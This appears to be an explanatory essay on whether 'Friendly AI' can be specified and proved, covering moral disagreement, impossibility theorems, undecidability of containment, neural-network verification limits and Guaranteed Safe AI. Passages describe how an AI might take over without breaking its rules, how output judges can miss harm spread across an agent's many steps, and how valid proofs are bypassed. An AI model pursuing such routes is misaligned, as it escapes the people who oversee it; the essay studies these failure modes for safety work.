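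Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2022, quoted in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. A "sovereign" AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection and could safely run everything without accepting human input, while a "corrigible" one has imperfect values but still does not seize control. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, and should not try to build a sovereign. Humans fit neither description, since they resist being killed or brainwashed and so are not corrigible, but they are not trying to wipe everyone out.

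Carlsmith also expects the more modest target to tolerate more error. Two honest people might disagree about whether some bizarre case counts as lying and still refuse all the same lies in everyday life. They use honesty to rule out certain actions. If they instead tried to create the most honest universe possible, they would push their slightly different concepts of honesty to an extreme. Carlsmith has seen arguments that values are fragile under extreme optimization, but no comparable argument that small flaws in this kind of restraint lead to catastrophe.

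Restraint can still fail, because an AI that wants some distant outcome badly enough may look for a harmful plan that its rules do not forbid, such as a way to take over the world without lying. Carlsmith thinks this danger is greatest when an AI has many easy routes to power. So even the modest target depends partly on limiting what the AI can do.

Littman's remark that humans aren't provably friendly either is a good objection to demanding a proof before an AI may do ordinary work under supervision. A shop owner, for example, hires a cashier on references and counts the till every evening. The remark is a weak objection to demanding a proof before giving an AI power that nobody could take back, because people have never had good reason to trust one another with that much power.

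"Safe with total power" is less clearly a coherent target. If people would still want different things after careful reflection, a ruler perfect by Maya's standards might be poor by Tom's. No mind could then be safe for everyone in this sense unless people found an acceptable way to combine what they want.

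## Does moral disagreement leave anything to specify?

Combining what people want is hard for three reasons. People disagree with one another, so a designer has to decide whose values to write down. Many people also hold conflicting principles, so a specification of even one person's values may contradict itself. And values change, partly because of AI if Großmann is right, so a specification that suits people today may not suit them in fifty years.

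### How much people differ

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured moral differences with a game-like website. Visitors saw a self-driving car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and they chose between the two. Each session presented 13 accidents, which varied in nine ways, such as the age, sex and number of the people at risk and whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

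The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than old ones. The strength of these preferences varied by region, and Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up largely of Latin American countries. The differences were mostly of degree. Among the 492,921 people who also answered questions about themselves, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine average preferences.

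The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They also had no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether the missing option mattered, using 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women, much as on the website. In another group, who could also answer that the car should treat both equally, 97.9% gave that answer.

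Awad and colleagues replied that the third option was attractive partly because it left out the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray reworded it, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. The website had also let visitors set sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still mostly favoured the young. Their earlier choices had favoured people of higher status, but on the sliders they wanted rich and poor treated equally.

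An AI that learned from the choices alone would have learned to favour the rich, even though the people it learned from said they did not want that. Awad and colleagues accept that the two methods may capture different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals' own inconsistent preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that any use of such dilemmas to verify a machine's ethics is a category mistake about the purpose of philosophers' thought experiments.

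Anthropologists' records give an impression of much more agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies, which an earlier project had selected to represent every region of the world. Of the 962 relevant judgements they found, 961 were favourable. In the exception, one observer reported that the Chuuk of the Pacific admired open theft because it shows dominance. Seven other passages describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

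The records are patchy, however. Approval of property turned up in 54 of the 60 societies but approval of fair division in only nine, perhaps because few observers wrote about it. Alfano, Cheong and Curry later used software to search records of 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most of them (*Moral universals*, 2024). This supports the first study's findings, though the two studies share an author and an archive.

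People who share a value may still want opposite things. Curry and colleagues counted going to war to defend one's group as a form of helping it, and avenging a relative's death as a form of helping family. Two villages can both prize loyalty and kill each other because of it. Some societies also seemed to rank family above the group, while others did the reverse, but the study could not measure this because it recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much. So an AI could learn from the study that people almost everywhere consider loyalty good, but not which side to take when loyalties conflict.

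### A vote that runs in a circle

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Lena have to choose a future for humanity. In future A people stay on Earth, in B they settle other planets, and in C they live in virtual worlds.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Lena | C | A | B |

Rosa and Lena prefer A to B, Rosa and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Lena prefer C to A. Whichever future an AI picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. Voting in rounds does not help, because whoever sets the order of the votes decides which future wins. If A faces B and the winner faces C, then C wins, but if B faces C first and the winner faces A, then A wins.

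If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce such a circle. But "choose what the majority prefers" isn't a complete specification if it sometimes gives no answer.

Suppose we add a future D, in which humanity dies out, and all three people rank it last. D then loses to each of the others by three votes to none. So "never choose D" is a clear instruction, even though "choose the best future" is not. An AI could avoid D by choosing at random among A, B and C, or by letting the three people keep arguing.

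The same idea works for any number of people. The AI would count one future as better than another only if everyone does. This can't produce a circle as long as each person's ranking is consistent, because if everyone prefers X to Y and everyone prefers Y to Z, everyone prefers X to Z. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared. Here it puts D below everything else and leaves A, B and C unranked against each other.

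This rule is weak because one dissenter can remove any comparison. Some people would prefer extinction to a future full of suffering, and among eight billion people a few probably prefer extinction to any alternative. A ban on D then needs a basis other than unanimity, such as a very large majority or everyone else's right not to be killed. People can defend such a basis, but they can't claim that everyone agrees with it.

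An AI also has to choose actions without being sure where they will lead. Almost anything it does, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so a ban on all such risk would forbid everything. Designers would have to set a limit. Although Rosa and Sam both rank D last, Rosa might accept a one-in-a-million risk to reach the future she wants while Sam would not. Telling the AI to make extinction as unlikely as possible would be worse, because the AI might lock everyone up to stop them inventing dangerous things.

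### When one person's principles conflict

Rosa, Sam and Lena each know what they want, and the circle appears only when someone combines their votes. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) is about a harder case, in which principles that a single person might hold form a circle.

Eckersley sets aside the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known theorem about voting. It applies when nobody can compare how strongly different people feel and when voters need a reason to be honest, and he thinks neither condition has to hold for an AI. If an AI knew that Rosa cared desperately about staying on Earth and the others hardly minded, it would have a good reason to choose A.

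He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which apply even if an AI knows exactly how well everyone's life would go. The simplest uses four principles:

1. There is some population of people with equally excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making existing people better off while adding more people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
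3. If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have an equal life slightly better than the worst-off have now.
4. Of two populations of the same size, each with no inequality, the one in which everyone is better off is better.

Each principle sounds reasonable. Suppose we score lives so that 100 is excellent and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living, and that a thousand people at 100 would satisfy the first principle. By the second principle, raising them to 101 and adding a vast number of people at 1 makes things no worse. By the third, putting everyone at 2 is at least as good, provided that enough people were added. By the fourth, raising everyone to 3 is an improvement. The vast population at 3 must therefore be better than the original thousand at 100, which contradicts the first principle.

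The proof assumes that an AI ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equally good, and that if it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. Any AI that scores outcomes and prefers higher scores meets both assumptions, so no such scoring can satisfy all four principles. Learning the scores from people's judgements would not help, because the result would still be a complete ranking.

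Someone willing to give up a principle can still produce a complete ranking. Some philosophers do this by accepting that enough barely worthwhile lives would be better than a thousand excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a disputed choice into a system that makes decisions about human lives.

He recommends leaving some comparisons open. At least two in the circle must be open, because if only one were, the others would form a chain joining its two ends and settle it. Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one principle in the circle, so with four principles, at least one must have at least a 25% chance of being broken. With n principles, that minimum is 1/n.

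An AI that leaves some comparisons open still has to act. It could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that a powerful AI with a perfectly certain, open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is unsure of its goal usually will not. If he is right, it may be safer to leave some comparisons open, even when designers could settle them.

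These theorems concern choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. A program that schedules trains does not have to make such choices, but Eckersley points out that hospitals and governments already do.

### What people would want if they knew more

One way to reduce both disagreement and inconsistency is to work out what people would want after learning and thinking more, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but he actually hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the killing once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count it as something Fred really wants.

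CEV weighs how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. It also requires less agreement to stop something than to bring it about. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open, and if those wishes are too chaotic to work out at all, it must stop "visibly and safely".

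Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would ever converge. Predicting what people would come to want gives a range of possible futures, and there may be no answer that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky's provision for a safe stop partly answers this, but Hibbard replied that an AI that stops does nothing to prevent someone else from building a different one. He thought Yudkowsky's advice to stay out of politics made this problem worse. This is a serious objection to CEV as a plan for the world, but it does not make the target incoherent.

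Hibbard also asked how the AI would recognise what people want. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of basing an AI's values on expressions of happiness, because such an AI might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces, yet he expected his own system to recognise human screams. Hibbard's complaint is fair, because even with a complete scan of Fred's brain, an AI would need some way to tell a considered wish from a passing urge.

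A further complaint that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history is weaker, since Yudkowsky allows for decisions that humanity has not yet made. Hibbard himself proposed combining everyone's happiness with a formula that gives extra weight to unhappiness. But a formula that scored every possible population would rank them completely, so it would have to violate one of Arrhenius's principles.

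Nobody has carried out such an extrapolation. Rosa, Sam and Lena might all choose B if they knew more, or Rosa might still love the Earth just as much. If they still disagreed, CEV would probably rule out D and leave the rest open. Under CEV, forbidding something requires much less convergence than choosing what future an AI should create.

### Principles from a fair process

Another reply is to stop looking for one set of values that everyone shares. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral principles. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) goes further and argues that the proper target is principles that come out of a fair process.

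They reject the two popular alternatives of aligning AI with people's intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect. For example, an AI that chooses between tenants for a landlord could do exactly what the landlord intends and still owe the rejected applicants a justification.

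One objection is that people also disagree about fairness. Großmann accepts that this approach is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, for instance, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If one person needs a drug to survive and two others want it for headaches, that standard favours the first, while an ordinary vote might not. Rosa, Sam and Lena could disagree about whether to vote, draw lots or weigh their claims, and their combined rankings of those methods could also form a cycle.

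Moving a disagreement from outcomes to processes can still make it smaller. Two children who both want the bigger piece of cake may both accept that one cuts and the other chooses, a method Curry and colleagues list among the ancient and widespread ways of settling disputes. Adults often obey governments they voted against because they accept the election. A process only needs enough people to put up with it, even if it isn't everyone's favourite. We don't know whether people all over the world could agree on one for AI, and some of those affected, such as people not yet born, could not take part.

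Disagreement about a process also doesn't make its results unclear. "Follow the rules this assembly adopts" can be a precise instruction even if the person following it thinks the assembly is unfair. The objection is stronger against the claim that such an AI would be friendly to all humanity.

Current methods are a long way from such a process. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human ratings, and training an AI to follow a written list of principles. It concludes that where reasonable people disagree, none of the three gives an AI's answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

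Principles that everyone accepts also need interpreting. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a worrying test result, and the chatbot's principles require it both to tell the truth and to reduce patients' anxiety. Someone judging its answers for training has to decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this role to that of a judge in court and argues that it comes with too much freedom and too little scrutiny. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of training comparisons, the principles either conflict or favour neither answer. A fair process would therefore have to cover how people apply the principles as well as how they choose them.

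### Ruling out only grave harms

The least ambitious reply is to specify only what an AI must never do, such as exterminate or enslave people, and let humans decide everything else. There is some evidence that people agree more about serious wrongs. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement on how far people should tolerate various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them.

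People can agree that something is gravely wrong and still disagree about the exceptions. In another study that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for relatives to take vengeance, and 38 of those considered it a duty. People also disagree about war, abortion and assisted dying. So "never kill" would need a long list of exceptions, and people would argue over them. "Never exterminate humanity" would need few exceptions, if any, but it wouldn't protect anyone from lesser harms.

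A short list can also leave out something terrible. If slave owners had written such a list in 1800, it might not have mentioned slavery. People need to be able to correct the list, but an AI that can influence their values may also influence their corrections. One precaution would be to forbid the AI to manipulate people or change the list, though someone would then have to define the difference between persuasion and manipulation.

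An AI could also obey every prohibition on the list without being friendly. A powerful AI could obey "never exterminate humanity" by keeping ten people alive in a cellar and using the rest of the world for its own purposes. This is another example of the fragility of value. A list of grave harms is more useful for an AI that has limited power and that people can correct than for one with total power.

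Moral disagreement is strong evidence against a complete ranking of futures that everyone would accept. Eckersley's theorems make even one person's complete ranking hard to reconcile with strong moral intuitions. But moral disagreement is much weaker evidence against a partial specification. "Do not exterminate humanity" is a coherent requirement however much people disagree about the best future, provided that someone sets a limit on acceptable risk. An AI that met this requirement could still fall far short of being Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

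## What can be proved about a complex mind?

Even if people agreed on a requirement such as "do not exterminate humanity" and a limit on acceptable risk, and wrote both down precisely, someone would still have to show that a particular AI meets the requirement. Some researchers argue that this is mathematically impossible for any sufficiently capable AI. Others reply that mathematics rules out only a general method, and that builders can design an AI so that people can prove things about it.

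### Why no program can check every program

The case against proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program, H, could read any program and any input and always report correctly whether the program would stop on that input. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H reports that it would stop, Contrary loops forever, and if H reports that it would run forever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports it will do. H is wrong about Contrary, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop on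 a given input undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is printing a rude word. Given any program T and input I, a programmer can write a new program that silently runs T on I and then prints a rude word. The new program prints the word only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell which programs print rude words could therefore always tell which programs stop, which is impossible.

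In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same construction to harm. Their program, HaltHarm, runs a program T on an input I in isolation, then runs a procedure that harms people. It harms people only if T stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that containing one is impossible.

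The theorem uses a strict definition of containment, however. The controller has to block everything that would harm people and allow everything else. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious controller that allows only programs someone has proved harmless, although this controller would also block many harmless programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions of this kind could help. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The sensors are a real difficulty, because a proof would have to account for the world they measure. The language is a smaller difficulty, because the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote most of it in the general-purpose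 language C and still proved that it meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues also compare a superintelligence with Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. The five-state record holder runs for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if people could not settle even these, a superintelligence must be much harder. In 2024, however, an online group settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. The general problem of whether a Turing machine will stop is still undecidable, but people could prove what these particular machines do.

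The same theorem applies to people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". Suppose Nadia vows to work through a computer program by hand, however long it takes, and to hit her brother if it stops. No general procedure can predict, for every program she might choose, whether she will hit him. This doesn't imply that all sisters are unkind, or that Nadia's neighbour, who made no such vow, is dangerous.

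### How hard neural networks are to check

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks that do a limited amount of arithmetic for each output. Checking a single output's calculation is decidable, but checking every possible input can take far too long.

Großmann cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units is NP-complete. These units turn negative numbers into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it. Großmann also cites Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), who found that checking simple properties of one kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed for the worst cases grows exponentially. Each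 attention step in this kind of transformer picks out a single position in the text, whereas the language models people use combine information from many positions. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to check.

A toy network shows why such proofs can take so much work. Its input is a number between 0 and 1. Two units each pass that number on, and the output is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The output is always 1, and we want to prove that it never falls below 0.5. A quick method called interval bound propagation tracks only the range of each unit, which here is 0 to 1. It doesn't use the fact that the units are always equal, so it puts the output between 0 and 2. If we split the input range in half, each unit varies by only 0.5 within each half, and the method puts the output between 0.5 and 1.5, which completes the proof.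 But halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 cases to check, and with 300 inputs there would be more cases than atoms in the observable universe.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses such results to argue that no method of certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once if alignment has to hold over an unlimited range of inputs, although a method can have any two of these properties. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, a complete method certifies every aligned one, and a tractable method has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

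Part of the argument rests on two limits on verification. For ordinary feedforward networks, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers, a sound and complete verification method cannot be tractable unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions. For designs that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out such a method however long it runs. Agarwal points out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the language models people use, because they read a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision. The first limit still applies to them.

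Tests can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers from both, and so can't reject the misaligned system without also rejecting the aligned one.

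This part of the argument assumes that the tester learns about a system only by trying inputs. Someone who could read the system's threshold would have the answer, just as someone who knows the steps of a sorting procedure can prove that it always works. Developers can read every number in their networks, so this limit does not apply to them. The hardness result still does, because working out a large network's behaviour from its numbers is harder than reading a single threshold.

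Agarwal also tried interval bound propagation on a small trained network with 32 hidden units. The method certified the required behaviour across 49% of the region where the network was meant to show it, but was inconclusive at 64%. The network's own errors may partly explain this, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

Developers have to decide which of the three properties to give up. Methods that give up speed can handle moderately sized networks, such as those that control simple devices. Tests and ratings, which developers rely on now, give up soundness, so a dangerous system may pass. Completeness is the easiest to give up for someone trying to build a friendly AI, because they need only one AI that is both friendly and certifiable, and can discard others that might also have been friendly.

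### Designing a system for proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that builders should not start with an arbitrary AI, but could start with a few operations already proven to have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

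If a machine always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, its alignment is decidable, because someone could in principle try every input and check every output. In practice this may be hopeless, since a message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, can take more than 10^240 forms. A machine that always halts can also still do something terrible before it stops.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding option, filtering the AI's outputs. A separate program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead. Every output then meets the judge's standard, whatever the AI's goals. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge would be the main difficulty in practice.

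They also warn that putting an AI in a loop, as people do when they build agents, can undo the guarantee. The agent may never stop, and a judge that looks at one output at a time may miss harm that builds up over many. For example, an agent might send a pensioner ten innocent-looking emails that together persuade her to hand over her savings. A limit on the number of steps would make the agent stop, but it could still do this kind of harm before reaching the limit.

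*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the trilemma holds even for finite machines that always halt, because checking them is so hard in the worst case that no method can be sound, complete and tractable. A builder who has already given up completeness can accept this, since it does not rule out a method that is sound and tractable.

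### Guaranteed Safe AI

A filter checks what an AI outputs, but people care about the effects. The same medical advice might save one patient and kill another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes proofs about effects, which need three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

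The specification for a robot cart in a warehouse might be that it must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the sensors detect anyone before they come within 10 metres. The cart starts braking half a second after detection and slows by 2 metres per second every second. If it is moving at 3 metres per second, it travels 1.5 metres before it brakes and 2.25 metres while braking. This takes 2 seconds, in which a person can cover at most 4 metres. Together they cover at most 7.75 metres, which is less than 10, so the cart always stops in time.

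This proof covers everything people might do at up to 2 metres per second, so nobody has to predict what they will do or prove that they are sensible. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling humans as a set of possible behaviours like this because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Likewise, a neural network that nobody understands could choose the cart's route, as long as a simple controller limits the speed and applies the brakes.

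But someone sprinting at 5 metres per second would cover 10 metres in those 2 seconds, and the cart might hit them. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes that nobody moves that fast.

Now suppose a verifier proves that the chance of failure is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the proof gives no protection and failure could be certain. The overall chance of failure could then be as high as

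0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 1,

which is just over 1%, or about ten million times the proved figure. Improving the proof to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, while halving the chance of a wrong model would halve the total. A wrong model need not lead to failure, of course. But even if it did so only one time in a thousand, the overall chance of failure would be about one in 100,000, still 10,000 times the proved figure.

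A guarantee weakens as the period it covers gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A proof that covers n steps then guarantees success only with probability (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000 and each step is a day, the guarantee falls to about 69% after ten years.

They want the world model to include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. This is sensible, but someone still has to estimate that uncertainty, and nobody can be sure they have thought of every way the model might be wrong.

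Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI could carry out an elaborate plan to seize power only if it could predict the results of its actions, so if AI can be that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This is only a partial answer, because finding one harmful plan that works might take a less accurate model than ruling out every harmful plan. More convincingly, they add that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

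The cart is also a long way from Friendly AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. The cart's rule is at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense would need something much closer to level 7.

### Valid proofs that miss the danger

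Cryptographers have long dealt with valid proofs that left out an attack. Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI essay on mathematical proofs begins with an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by a public number n, and keeps the remainder. The system's owner makes n by multiplying two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently decrypt these messages could also find the primes. People called the system "provably secure" because finding the primes is believed to be very hard when n is large, though nobody had proved that it is.

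Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out a different weakness. An attacker could trick the owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100, divides by 77, and sends the owner the remainder, 23. The owner looks for a number whose square also leaves a remainder of 23, and may find 32, since 32² = 1,024 = 13 × 77 + 23. If the attacker sees this answer, they can break the system by subtracting 10 from 32. The difference, 22, shares the factor 11 with 77, so the secret primes are 11 and 7.

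Rabin's theorem was correct, and it explains the attack. It shows that decrypting messages makes it possible to find the primes, so an owner who decrypts messages for strangers helps them do so. The security claim applied only to attackers without such help. Other attackers have used a system's error messages or measured a computer's electricity use while it worked with secret data.

Faulty hardware can undermine a proof too. Computer memory stores data as electric charges in rows of tiny cells. In 2014 researchers showed that reading one row many thousands of times in quick succession can change the data in neighbouring rows, a fault known as rowhammer. Even with a valid proof that a program can never write to a protected part of memory, an attacker might still change the data there by repeatedly reading the rows beside it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have hacked formally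 verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and cite a 2019 review of rowhammer. As a remedy, they point to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to build systems up from simple hardware parts, with proofs based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. Such proofs would still rest on assumptions, though fewer and better-tested ones.

Mistakes are particularly likely in the definition of friendliness. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces an argument by Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He quotes Wei Dai's fear that someone will present a proof that a design is safe, and that the proof or its formal definition of "safety" will turn out to be wrong. Dai noted that cryptographers still make these mistakes after decades of work on such proofs.

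Karnofsky thought Dai understated the risks. A formal definition might fail to express the programmers' values, or the values themselves might turn out to be catastrophic. The AI's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if an AI's makers let it reshape the world, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its friendliness.

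He admitted he had no tight argument for this. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. When someone breaks an encryption system, cryptographers can publish a better one, but people might get no second chance with an all-powerful AI. This is a good reason not to rely on a proof alone, though it applies equally to any other untested plan.

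One reader replied that failing to aim for friendliness would be even worse. Another doubted that "friendliness" was a coherent concept and said that humans aren't human-friendly intelligences, "or this wouldn't even be a problem".

### Proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee that AGI is safe. However intelligent a machine is, it can't prove something false. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, and they cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore demand proofs from an AI they don't trust and check them without relying on it.

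In their plan, AI systems would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification. Special hardware would run only programs with such a proof. They do not generally expect the finished programs to be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They would also put checks at every stage of a dangerous process. For instance, to stop a terrorist from making a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones for spreading it would each need a proof of safety before operating.

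*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

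Dickson thinks that biology would be harder still. Proving that a new virus is harmless could mean simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered parts. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine.

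A reader called the essay unfair because some of the proposals are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that would not require simulating a human body. The reader is right about that example, though such a machine might still make a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to exclude. But Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote that design software would refuse to make anything not "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to that claim is strong.

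In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion numbers, is far too large for verification tools. A proof also can't safely treat those numbers as exact, because computers round them. For example, a computer that stores numbers in a common 32-bit format will add 1 to 100 million, subtract 100 million and get 0. Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid these problems by replacing the neural network with ordinary code, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can match machine learning at what it does best. If he is right, companies will be tempted to use the neural network without a proof.

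Hatfield-Dodds also objects that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. But the two approaches can help each other. To write down the warehouse model, the designers have to state how fast people can move, and someone may then ask what happens if a worker runs.

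### When AI writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism about automated proof has held up well. They reported that AI had proved 56.5% of the theorems in one standard collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. In 2023 they predicted that AI might soon prove things about programs much faster and better than people. In 2026 AI systems wrote many computer-checked proofs, including some of results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

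Despite this progress, the hardness results still limit any method, including one that an AI invents. A network not designed for verification may have no proof short enough for even a very good prover to find. But when designers have planned for a proof, producing it now takes much less human labour.

AI can now do more of the work of finding proofs. This matters most where the specification is easy to write, because finding the proof was a large part of the work there. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. People can specify that without settling any deep question about values, although a thief with a stolen password would still get in.

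The main obstacles to proving friendliness are now the specification and the world model. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, but expected modelling and specification to stay hard. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with his view, because a mathematician can give an AI an exact statement to prove, whereas nobody has an exact statement of friendliness.

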